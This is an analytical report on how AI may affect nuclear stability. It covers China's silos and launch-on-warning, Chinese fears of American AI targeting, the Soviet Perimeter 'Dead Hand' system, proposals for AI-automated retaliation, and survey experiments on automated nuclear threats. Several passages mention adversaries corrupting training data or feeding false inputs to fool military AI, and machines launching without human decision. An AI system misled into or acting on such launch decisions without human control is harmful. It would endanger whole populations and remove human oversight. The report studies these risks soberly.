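At sea, China is relying on longer-range missiles. In July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. *The stronger China's strategic nuclear forces are* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, cited analysts who thought it was probably the JL-3, which can fly more than 10,000 km. That range lets a submarine threaten at least part of the United States from waters near China, where the Chinese navy can protect it.

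### Firing before the attack lands

Missiles in silos can reliably survive an accurate attack only if they are launched before it arrives. The Pentagon thinks China intends to use its new silos for "early warning counterstrike", the Chinese term for launching on warning.

China has been building the sensors for an early warning counterstrike. It probably put two more infrared warning satellites into orbit in 2024 and early 2025, according to the Heritage Foundation, which draws on the Pentagon's report. The satellites can reportedly detect a missile about 90 seconds after launch, and an alert could reach a command centre within three or four minutes of launch. Large ground radars could probably pick up the missile while it was still thousands of kilometres away. In December 2024 China also launched several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as such a counterstrike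 would require.

That leaves enough time to respond to a missile fired from the American Midwest, which takes about half an hour to arrive. In the ten-minute submarine attack that Pimpale describes, an alert that took four minutes would leave China six minutes to judge the warning, decide, send the order and launch. In Blair's timeline, American missiles need five to ten minutes to leave their silos after the president has chosen an option. China's silo fields are far enough inland that many missiles would take longer than ten minutes to reach them, but the possibility of having so little time helps explain why Chinese planners care so much about speed.

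China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Early warning counterstrike is consistent with that promise only if the warning is correct. If it is false, China will have started a nuclear war while believing that it was retaliating. The promise may even make early launch more attractive, because a government that has ruled out striking first can limit its losses only by building forces that survive an attack or by firing them before the attack lands.

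The promise also gives little guidance about conventional attacks on nuclear forces. A Chinese expert cited by Richter and Tom wrote in 2022 that nobody can tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight carries a conventional or nuclear warhead, and that this might force countries to consider using nuclear weapons pre-emptively. Richter and Tom themselves think China wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth bombers mainly to shoot them down.

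### Missed attacks and false alarms

There is some evidence that, of the two errors, Chinese researchers worry more about missing something real. *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman, 2018) is a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings on military AI and autonomy, by authors at universities, weapons institutes and military academies. As Richter and Tom summarise the result, these authors were mainly looking for ways to avoid this error, unlike American military analysts.

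This is a reasonable priority for a country with few weapons. If the United States failed to notice an attack, it would still have some of its 14 missile submarines at sea. China has six missile submarines, and one Chinese expert considers all of them inferior to those of the other nuclear powers.

The 904 texts are uncertain evidence about nuclear policy. Most of them were technical work on improving existing military equipment, and engineers who design sensors naturally worry about missed detections. The texts also date from 2018 or earlier. Chinese researchers have since published studies on what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, how to suppress them, and how to filter them out by combining several radar scans.

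Richter and Tom argue that these studies are part of a pattern in which Chinese researchers look for technical solutions to false alarms and rarely propose rules or procedures that would slow the response. A 2020 textbook on strategy from China's National Defense University treats rapid response and high alert for land-based missiles as essential and contains very little about false alarms. More recently, a head of research for the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

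Researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang have also tried to recognize ballistic missiles faster by combining data from many sensors. China now has both the satellites and the radars it would need to require that two kinds of sensor agree, but Richter and Tom think it probably has no such rule.

They admit they can't be very confident of this, because China keeps its launch procedures secret. They rely largely on what Chinese authors don't discuss in public, but a military could follow a strict rule without publishing papers about it. They would change their minds if they learned that fused assessments play only a supporting role, that China runs a separate algorithm for each type of sensor, or that its leaders have begun to discuss false alarms.

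Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have a system for automated retaliation. In 2021 an expert writing in the army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as arguments against building one. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that higher readiness in all the major powers would make false alarms more likely.

So China fits Horowitz's proposition only in part. It has had good reason to doubt its second strike, and its researchers seem willing to rely on AI to interpret warnings. But the public evidence suggests that it has not come close to letting software decide to launch. Research papers on data fusion also don't prove that anyone has installed it in a warning centre.

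### What Chinese experts hope for and fear

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing gave an early account of the Chinese worry in 2018. According to Saalman's summary of their report in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), they thought AI could upset the balance between major powers by weakening the credibility of retaliation, even if it didn't make a disarming strike possible. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers had raised fears of this in both China and Russia. Countries might end up choosing between attacking too early and losing the war.

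The same researchers also saw ways to reduce the danger. Better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information about a rival's intentions, which they often have to guess at. A state could also harden its silos, attack the enemy's sensors, or deceive the enemy's AI, but the researchers recognised that these countermeasures might make misjudgement more likely.

More recent Chinese writing covers a wider range of dangers, according to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology fear that AI-enabled cyberattacks could "paralyse" nuclear systems so fast that nobody could work out who was responsible. A country that planned to launch on warning would then be under great pressure to use its weapons. Others worry that terrorists could use "smart intrusions" to set nuclear powers against each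 other.

An article in the *PLA Daily* described drone swarms that might get through layered air defences and destroy launchers, command posts and warning radars. It called the result "unilaterally assured destruction", a play on the Cold War term "mutual assured destruction".

Chinese sceptics answer that drones with conventional explosives can't destroy reinforced silos, have much shorter ranges than ballistic missiles, and would have difficulty reaching launchers in remote mountain caves. Western sceptics raise much the same objections.

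Many Chinese experts hope that AI will help with early warning. They expect commanders in a crisis to have more information than they can absorb, and think software could screen it, separate real alarms from false ones and suggest responses. Others warn that there is too little good training data, that an enemy could learn how a model weighs evidence and then show or hide things to mislead it, and that faked recordings of leaders could deceive intelligence services.

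Some Chinese experts also see an opportunity to track missile submarines with cheap underwater drones, which could wait at the narrow passages the submarines must use and then follow them. Others doubt that any navy could build enough drones to cover so much water.

*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review, published in November 2026, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. The review found widespread fear that American AI would help to find and destroy China's missiles. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut American decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing.

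The 90-second claim seems far-fetched as a description of American nuclear practice. Faster software wouldn't shorten the wait of at least ten minutes for radar confirmation. If the United States were attacking first, it could choose when to strike and wouldn't need to decide in 90 seconds. The figure makes more sense for a conventional strike on a launcher that is about to move. But Chinese planners who believe the claim have a reason to shorten China's response time, whether or not it is true.

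Saalman notes that Chinese academic analyses draw heavily on Western writing, especially American. Some of the fears in these studies may therefore have come from American articles about what AI might do. Researchers who want funding to match an American capability also have an incentive to describe it as frightening.

### The United States as a source of fear

Zhang thinks the Chinese build-up is above all a response to American counterforce weapons and missile defences. How far it goes will depend heavily on what the United States decides to build. A Chinese planner can't easily tell an American force designed for damage limitation from one designed for a first strike.

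According to China Brief, Chinese analysts see even the US decision to put AI into parts of its command system as a threat to China's ability to retaliate. They expect China to respond by making its missiles more mobile and better at penetrating defences.

Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, argues that widening gaps in perception shape the nuclear relationship between the United States and China more than deliberate design does. American officials seem to interpret China's build-up very differently from Zhang. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes Christopher Yeaw, a US official, as telling the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that China might reach parity within four or five years.

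Parity in warheads on that schedule looks very unlikely. China has added about 47 warheads a year since 2019. It would have to add more than 600 a year to match the American stockpile of about 3,700 in five years, and almost 240 a year to match only the 1,800 or so that the United States has deployed. The Pentagon's forecast of just over 1,000 by 2030 implies adding about 100 a year. Parity in land-based missiles is closer, since the Pentagon thinks China already has about 400 long-range missiles, roughly as many as the United States keeps in silos.

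American planners also have to consider Russia, which has about as many deployed warheads as the United States. The last treaty limiting both countries' long-range forces expired in February 2026. Having two large rivals makes it harder to answer the old question of whether enough American weapons would survive a surprise attack, because a president might have to retaliate against one rival while still deterring the other.

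Some Americans also fear for their submarines. Saalman cites a 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argued that AI, quantum computing and better sensors threaten the submarines' survival. The paper suggested exploring truck-mounted missiles as a supplement. Chinese experts fear that AI will find their missile trucks, so each country may come to think the other's hiding places are safer. Spreading weapons across land and sea still makes sense if nobody knows whether those on land or those at sea will become easier to find.

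So far this worry hasn't changed American forces much. Schneider complained in July 2026 that the United States had done nothing to increase its deployed weapons, and that the extra money for new weapons seemed mainly to prevent further delays.

### Where the American nuclear enterprise uses AI

The American nuclear enterprise has adopted AI most in work far removed from a launch decision. The agency that maintains the warheads uses it to model ageing weapons, design components and search for new materials. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would give up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories access to its models and help install one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The Air Force has used drones to scan the surface of B-52 bombers for maintenance.

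Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the Trident submarine missile. The Minuteman missile in American silos has a sophisticated guidance system, but it doesn't learn or adapt as an AI system would.

Command and control is harder to assess. An Air Force centre lists warning and communications equipment among the systems where AI might be useful, but that doesn't show they already use it. In June, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mentioned cybersecurity for the nuclear command system as one area where work continued.

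Kimball (2026), of the Arms Control Association, is more alarmed, writing in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing" to put AI tools into both conventional and nuclear command systems. The two accounts may differ less than they appear to, because a military that hurries to adopt AI for intelligence and planning risks the indirect influence that Shanahan fears, even if nobody has made nuclear AI a priority. The Pentagon has already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

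The United States generally fits Horowitz's proposition well. It has the most secure second strike of any country, and it has turned down at least one tempting use of automation. While developing the B-21 bomber, the Air Force considered whether the aircraft needed a crew. The general in charge of its bombers and land-based missiles said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions, and the United States decided against an uncrewed nuclear version.

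### Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea

Russia has been more willing to consider uncrewed nuclear weapons. Besides Poseidon, Russian sources have discussed uncrewed bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests that Russia is more willing because it sees its conventional forces as inferior to those of the United States. But an autocrat who distrusts his own officers would also have reason to want uncrewed weapons, so we can't tell from Russia's case which explanation is right.

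India could be a more useful test, because it is a democracy with a much smaller arsenal than the great powers. Like China, it promises not to use nuclear weapons first, although it keeps the option of using them in response to a major biological or chemical attack. If doubts about its ability to launch a second strike were enough to make a state take risks with AI, India might be among the first to do so.

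The public record shows little sign that the fear has changed India's nuclear forces. A 2022 catalogue of military AI from India's defence ministry doesn't contain the word "nuclear", and Saalman met a "concerted refusal" when she tried to discuss the subject with Indian envoys to the United Nations. The uses she did find are peripheral. India reportedly uses AI in manufacturing ballistic missiles. Its Rafale jets, which can carry nuclear weapons, have an image processor that works up to 100 times faster than earlier models. Its underwater drones might one day watch Chinese and Pakistani vessels. None of these gives software a role in a nuclear decision, but because the government won't discuss the subject, it could be either avoiding such a role or pursuing one in secret.

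Horowitz names Pakistan and North Korea as states that might be tempted to automate because they feel vulnerable, but gives no example of a nuclear AI system in either country. For now, automation in these countries is only a prediction of the theory and can't count as evidence for it.

Pakistan may have particular reason to worry about conventional attacks on its nuclear forces. In a warning about AI-enabled targeting, Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. He doesn't name the target or explain what part AI played, so the case is better evidence that conventional war can threaten nuclear forces than that AI caused the threat.

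### How much of this is about AI?

The timing of China's nuclear buildup suggests that its main causes predate the fear of AI. According to Zhang, China came to see the United States as its main adversary in the years after 2011. Its earlier force had been built to reach Soviet cities and could do almost nothing to the United States. Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16 set the scale of the new force, and construction of the silos began around 2020, before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022.

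AI could still have had an early influence. The Tsinghua researchers were already writing about AI and mobile launchers in 2018, and one of China's main missile makers had begun to apply deep learning to radar data by 2015. But China would have had strong reasons to build silos even if machine learning had never worked.

| Chinese change | Older reason for it | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| About 320 new silos | Accurate American missiles and missile defences could leave a small force with no survivors | Less confidence that missiles on trucks can hide |
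| Warning satellites and radars | Silo missiles must leave before an accurate attack lands | Faster fusion of sensor data, and fear of faster American targeting |
| Longer-range submarine missiles | Chinese submarines are few and perform poorly | Fear of drones and sensors in narrow passages |

China's silos are the most ambiguous case. If China were worried only about AI finding its missile trucks, the obvious answer would be more decoys and tunnels. But a government that expected hiding to fail in the long run might well prefer hundreds of silos with missiles it could launch quickly. The silos would look the same whatever the reason for building them, so satellite photographs can't show China's motive.

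The fear of precision weapons is older than the fear of AI, and the two have gradually merged. Zhang Yan, a scholar at China's National Defense University, argued in 2018 that accurate conventional weapons and information networks could threaten nuclear forces. Software that finds targets faster makes the same weapons more dangerous. When Chinese authors today blame AI for the threat, part of what they fear is probably the missiles that the AI would guide.

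Countries also build nuclear forces for status and to resist political pressure. Chinese leaders originally wanted the bomb partly to break the superpowers' nuclear monopoly and resist blackmail. After the July 2026 submarine test, the Global Times wrote that a stronger arsenal would shatter the idea that "absolute military superiority" lets one side exert pressure at will. A country might build a large force for that reason even if it was sure its old one would survive a surprise strike.

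Domestic politics could explain some of China's emphasis on speed without any new fear of the United States. Xi's reforms reorganised the whole military, and an officer who is promoted for making launches faster has little incentive to ask for another safeguard. This influence is harder to trace, because outsiders can see very little of how these decisions are made.

AI was probably a minor cause of China's silos, but it may be a larger cause of what China does next, particularly in how it processes warnings. The evidence seems too weak to attribute a fixed share of the build-up to AI.

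### What experts and leaders believe

There seems to be no good survey of what nuclear experts think AI will do to strategic stability. The nearest substitutes are reviews of Chinese writing, such as Saalman's and the New York Times's, but these cover only published views. Experts who think the danger is exaggerated may write about something else, and those in China may also avoid criticising official policy.

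Horowitz cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers in which the average respondent expected it to take about 45 years before an algorithm could do mathematical research. AI systems were doing it within ten. This matters for stability because Horowitz's doubts about tracking launchers and submarines rest on the assumption that AI and related technologies won't advance much faster than most experts expect. However, batteries, sensors and underwater communications may not have advanced as fast as the software.

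There is even less evidence about what leaders think. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 says that the country is improving its early warning, command and control, and rapid response. This confirms the direction of its policy but doesn't reveal the fear behind it. Sun and the other experts who describe Beijing's worries are interpreting their government without access to its private meetings. No public document shows Xi considering the chance that American AI could find China's missiles, or indicates how sure he would want to be of a warning before he fired them.

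The same gap affects Horowitz's proposition, which depends on how confident leaders are in their second strike. Analysts can count submarines and silos, but a leader with a strong force may still feel insecure, as American planners did for much of the Cold War. If analysts infer a leader's fear from the risks a state takes, they can't then use that fear to explain those risks.

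## Why would a state automate retaliation, and how do rivals react?

A state can make decapitation less tempting by building a system that retaliates even if its leaders are dead. Ellsberg's arithmetic gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose being struck first does 100 units of damage, and the victim's surviving weapons would do 80 if used. If the attacker sees an even chance that decapitation would prevent the order to retaliate, F, the damage it expects from retaliation, falls to 40. Fear alone then favours striking once an enemy attack looks more than 40 per cent likely. An automated system that cut the chance of no retaliation to one in ten would raise F to 72 and the threshold to 72 per cent. It would also make an unprovoked surprise attack less tempting, because the gain from disarming the victim would have to exceed 72 rather than 40.

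These benefits depend on the attacker knowing about the system and expecting it to be switched on. The Soviet Union built the best-known example, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", but kept it secret and apparently left it off in peacetime.

### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders began to fear a decapitation strike in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, described this fear in a 2009 Daily Kos interview. Vitalii Kataev, a former defence adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, said the Pershings couldn't reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible targets were the leaders in Moscow. He said his department saw the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night. His remarks appear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), a collection of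 interviews for the Pentagon.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, drew on interviews like these to reconstruct how Perimeter would have worked.

| Step | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaders switch the system on in a crisis | People |
| 2 | Sensors look for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory | Machine |
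| 3 | If they detect one, the system checks for communications with the General Staff | Machine |
| 4 | If no order to halt arrives within a set time, roughly 15 minutes to an hour, launch authority passes to duty officers in a bunker | Machine |
| 5 | The officers launch command rockets | People (disputed) |
| 6 | The rockets fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles | Machine |

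The command rockets are the best-documented part. Blair (1993) describes a 1984 exercise in which a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to one of these rockets at a test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew towards Kamchatka. The exercise tested the relay, but Blair doesn't mention any test of the sensors.

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether anyone had to approve the launch of the command rockets. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said the system was in place and that there was "no need for anyone to push a button". Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, told the same interviewer that the military had never built it. Hines and colleagues record Surikov as saying that Marshal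 Akhromeyev had rejected the design on Korobushin's advice.

Both accounts could be partly right if Akhromeyev rejected a fully automatic version and the military built one that left the last step to officers. Hoffman says Soviet leaders considered full automation but decided it was too risky. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* also describes officers in a bunker as the last safeguard. Horowitz and colleagues are less sure, because some officials who denied the system ever entered service may have been talking only about the fully automatic version.

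Even if officers made the final decision, they might not have been much of a safeguard. They would have known that their leaders had switched the system on, that the sensors had registered explosions, and that Moscow wasn't answering. A sensor fault combined with a communications failure could have looked the same. Petrov could telephone his superiors when he doubted his alarm, but the officers in the bunker would have received authority because nobody above them could be reached, and they had trained to use it.

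Leaving the system off in peacetime was a more reliable safeguard. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, Korobushin replied that it was "to be activated only during a crisis". But this means the system would have been off when a surprise attack came outside a crisis, and leaders could have used it only if they had enough warning to turn it on before they died.

### A system to restrain its owners

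Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, told Wired that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, according to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. That would help explain why it was kept secret, which seems odd for a deterrent. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and nothing would fire. If it was real, retaliation would follow even if the leader was killed. Without Perimeter, a leader might have launched on the warning for fear of losing the chance to retaliate.

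This makes sense, but the interviews don't show that Soviet leaders would have waited. Korobushin said his main objective had been to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. Orders from Moscow reached every launch site in only 13 seconds, so leaders could spend more than ten minutes deciding and still fire in time. Surikov said the basic Soviet plan was pre-emption, because the best-informed officials didn't trust their missiles and communications to work after an attack.

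The nuclear specialist Pavel Podvig argues in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) that the Soviet Union couldn't build its command system around early warning because it didn't have two dependable kinds of sensor. Korobushin, by contrast, described radar confirming satellite warnings about 14 minutes before impact. If Podvig is right, Soviet leaders had a strong reason to want a system that let them wait.

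Perimeter can't have deterred Americans who hadn't heard of it, whatever its value in Moscow. When Blair described it publicly in 1993, the CIA and the Pentagon refused to comment and some outside analysts doubted that it existed, according to *Life Imitates Cold War Art*. Sixteen years later, when a journalist described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, he still replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", ABC News reported.

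### Russia's position and Poseidon

Perimeter may still exist. ABC News reported in 2009 that it was in place on lower alert. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that Russia had modernised it, according to Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. He also warned that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emption if the United States put missiles in Europe again, which suggests he didn't think Perimeter was enough to solve the problem it was built for.

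Russia's formal position is that people decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology (2019) describes a command system that acts on a decision by the country's highest political and military leaders. But Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that Russia has made no public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Russia has also invested in AI, partly to analyse the data sent to a command centre that opened in Moscow in 2014 and supports both conventional and nuclear operations. None of this shows that Russia plans to let software order a launch.

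A person would decide to launch Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, but it would then cross the ocean on its own. Vladimir Putin confirmed its existence in March 2018 and presented it as an answer to American missile defences. One Russian source suggested it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects it to follow a simple, fairly direct route because that would be more reliable. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own target.

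Poseidon's main danger may be its slowness. At a reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and 57 hours from Bear Island, north of Norway. Russia and the United States might agree to stop fighting while it was still on its way. Russia could prevent a strike after a ceasefire by making the weapon recallable, but radio signals travel badly through seawater, and hackers might be able to exploit the recall channel.

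Poseidon would be of little use for a disarming strike because it can't reach inland silos or command posts. For the same reason, Horowitz and colleagues expect it to improve Russia's deterrent only marginally. In August 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) still listed underwater drones among the nuclear weapons Russia was developing.

### A proposal for an American system

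In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need its own dead hand. They feared that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones would leave too little time to respond to an attack. The article, which Schwartz and Horowitz quote, proposed "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

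The proposal addresses a real weakness, because submarines may survive an attack that kills the president and destroys the links they need to receive an order. But it has won little support. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces, argued in 2021 that a human should always be in the loop for targeting and using nuclear weapons, because the consequences require a moral judgement by people who are accountable for it.

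Horowitz and colleagues raised technical objections four months after the proposal appeared. An enemy could feed a neural network false data that it would misidentify with high confidence, or corrupt the data used to train it. They concluded that machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved greatly since 2019, so their conclusion needs revisiting, but nobody can yet test a retaliation system on real nuclear attacks.

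The benefits and risks of automating retaliation depend on what triggers the system. A system that launched on warning of an attack would save the most time, but a false alarm would lead directly to a nuclear launch. One that waited for nuclear explosions, as the Soviet Perimeter system did, would be much harder to set off by mistake. It would also have less need of modern AI, since Perimeter relied on simple sensors and fixed rules. A state worried about shrinking warning times therefore has a reason to choose the more dangerous design, while one worried only about decapitation could choose the safer one.

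### Would an automated threat work?

A government could also automate its nuclear weapons to help it win a crisis that it had started. Many scholars doubt that nuclear threats are much use for taking territory, because a state that carried one out against a nuclear rival would probably suffer devastating retaliation. They cite the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and its nuclear weapons failed to make India accept the result. But fear of retaliation would not stop a computer programmed to fire. Handing it the decision might therefore make a leader's threat more believable, just as a driver in a game of chicken can show that he won't swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

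Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British citizens and Members of Parliament. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin would make the final decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

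The first study, in September 2023, divided 800 members of the public between the two versions. People who read the automated version thought Russia was more likely to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, putting the chance 12.3 percentage points higher on average than those who read the human-controlled version. In the automated group, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent in the human-controlled group. In both groups, between 42 and 47 per cent still supported military action.

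The first study's wording may have exaggerated the contrast, because one group was told that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The second study removed that sentence and its counterpart about Putin, which left open the possibility that someone could override the machine. In the third study, 117 MPs read both reworded versions in random order.

| | Study 1: public | Study 2: public | Study 3: MPs |
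|---|---|---|---|
| Date and sample | September 2023, 800 people | February 2024, about 1,060 people | October 2024, 117 MPs |
| Effect of automation on perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Effect on willingness to cross the line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
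| Effect on perceived chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO stays back | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

Automation made the threat more believable in both studies of the public, but it significantly reduced willingness to fight only in the first. MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether or not a machine was in control, but they were less willing to cross the line when one was.

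That result fits poorly with the theory that people back down because automation makes them think nuclear use is more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about what a machine would do, even though their best guess was the same. MPs may also have thought that backing down from an unprecedented threat would be easier to explain to voters. The study did not test either explanation. Nine percentage points is also only about ten or eleven of the 117 MPs, and the average difference on the full seven-point scale of support and opposition was just 0.18.

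An explicit mention of nuclear weapons affected British MPs more than automation did. After reading a vague warning from Putin, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent. This rose to 38.5 per cent with an explicit nuclear threat under human control, and to 39.1 per cent with an automated one. A government that wants to frighten MPs could apparently get most of the effect without giving up human control.

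Another difficulty is that, in the first study, automation raised the public's estimate of the risk of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO fought and about 13 points if it did not. Someone comparing only these risks would have had no new reason to back down, because both rose by about the same amount. Backing down would help more if it persuaded Russia to switch the system off. Respondents may have assumed that it would, or the idea of a machine in charge may just have frightened them.

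In the first study, automation did not significantly increase respondents' general sense of threat from Russia, their support for military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament, although Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected it to provoke a backlash. Any explicit nuclear threat had already moved opinion so far that automation may not have been able to move it much further. If real voters reacted the same way, an aggressor would face less political backlash for automating a threat than for making an explicit one in the first place.

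### Proving it, and the risk of bluffing

In the scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system existed, so the participants didn't have to wonder whether it did. A real government would find it much harder to prove that it had one, because the code, like that of targeting software, is secret and easy to change. Horowitz and colleagues compare such a government to a driver in a game of chicken who has pulled off the steering wheel but can't show it to the other driver.

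If automated threats work, governments also have a reason to bluff about them. Schwartz and Horowitz think a bluff would be more believable from a government that was losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust the military. They also think a target might back down without being sure that the system was real. That is plausible, but their experiments didn't vary how sure participants were of this.

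A rival would also need to know what the machine was programmed to do. Perimeter would have responded to nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, to protect the country from destruction. The imaginary Russian system is also automated retaliation of a sort, but it would respond to NATO aircraft helping an ally, to protect a conquest. The owner could turn one kind of system into the other by changing the software, and might describe an aggressive system as purely defensive.

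Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that states threaten sanctions against any country they discover building such a system, and that NATO rehearse its response to an automated threat. Some rivals might try to disable the system instead. In war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, which Schwartz and Horowitz cite, many players who could exploit a software flaw in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. A dead hand may therefore make an attack more likely if a rival believes it can hack the system.

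### Does it prevent more wars than it causes?

Automating retaliation might make deliberate attack less likely and accidental war more likely, so its value depends on which change is larger. For example, if an automated system cut the chance of a rival's attempt to destroy a state's leadership in a severe crisis from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, it would prevent eight attacks in 10,000 such crises. If it launched by mistake in more than eight of those crises, it would cause more nuclear wars than it prevented.

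Nobody could confirm from experience that the system was safe enough. To be 95 per cent confident that it would launch by mistake in fewer than eight of every 10,000 crises, its owner would need to see it get through about 3,750 crises without an error. The benefit is just as uncertain, because nobody knows how often a rival would otherwise attack.

The calculation also assumes that the owner would behave the same way with or without the system. Yarynich argues that leaders with Perimeter would be less likely to launch on a false warning, which would be a large additional benefit. But a leader who felt safe from decapitation might also take greater risks in a crisis, and would keep the system on longer if it helped to intimidate a rival.

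### Other ways to guarantee a reply

A state that fears decapitation can authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with the leadership. This is called pre-delegation, and American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did it in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. A version of Perimeter that left the final decision to officers would be a form of pre-delegation in which sensors determined when the officers received their authority.

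A commander can notice that something doesn't fit, or decide that retaliation would serve no purpose. That makes pre-delegation less vulnerable than full automation to a single software error. But it gives more people the ability to start a nuclear war, and a commander might act without good reason or misread a communications failure as an attack. Leaders who fear a coup may therefore prefer a machine. Pre-delegation can also serve an aggressor, because a rival may back down if it fears that an officer in the field will fire without asking.

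Hardened command posts keep the decision to retaliate with national leaders. In 2020 Putin announced a new command post built to survive a nuclear attack and urged officials to keep improving the command system (The Moscow Times, 2020). A bunker helps only if leaders reach it in time and can still communicate from it. Russia can also prepare for that problem by raising its alert level, which can include activating reserve command centres and mobile relay stations, dispersing missiles on trucks and trains, and sending submarines out of port, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. A rival might mistake these steps for preparations to attack, but people can reverse them.

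A state can also automate communication without automating the decision to retaliate. In 1968 the United States introduced a system that could keep transmitting an order if an attack destroyed the command centres after someone had sent it. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that long-endurance drones could replace lost communications satellites, and that networks could automatically reroute messages around damage. A fault in such a network might delay or corrupt an order, but proper authentication should prevent it from creating one.

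Submarines at sea reduce the need to retaliate quickly. If they can stay hidden for weeks, a surviving successor has time to find out what happened, re-establish contact and decide how to respond. Submarines alone don't solve the problem of decapitation, because someone must still give the order or have given instructions in advance. States with few submarines, or with submarines that a rival can follow, would need a lot of money and time to build a force that could wait this long, so an automated system might look like a cheap substitute.

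## What have nuclear states promised about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have stated publicly that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons or of decisions to use them, but very little of this is set in law. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements and describes a "broad but loose consensus". Some governments promised to keep people involved in every important step from warning to launch, while others spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

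### Where the American promise came from

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended that the United States and other key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission, then moved to the White House and suggested that the government promise this. He recalled on ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would let AI make that decision. He thinks the promise got into American policy almost because the officials had more important things to argue about.

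In its Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of American nuclear policy, released in October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

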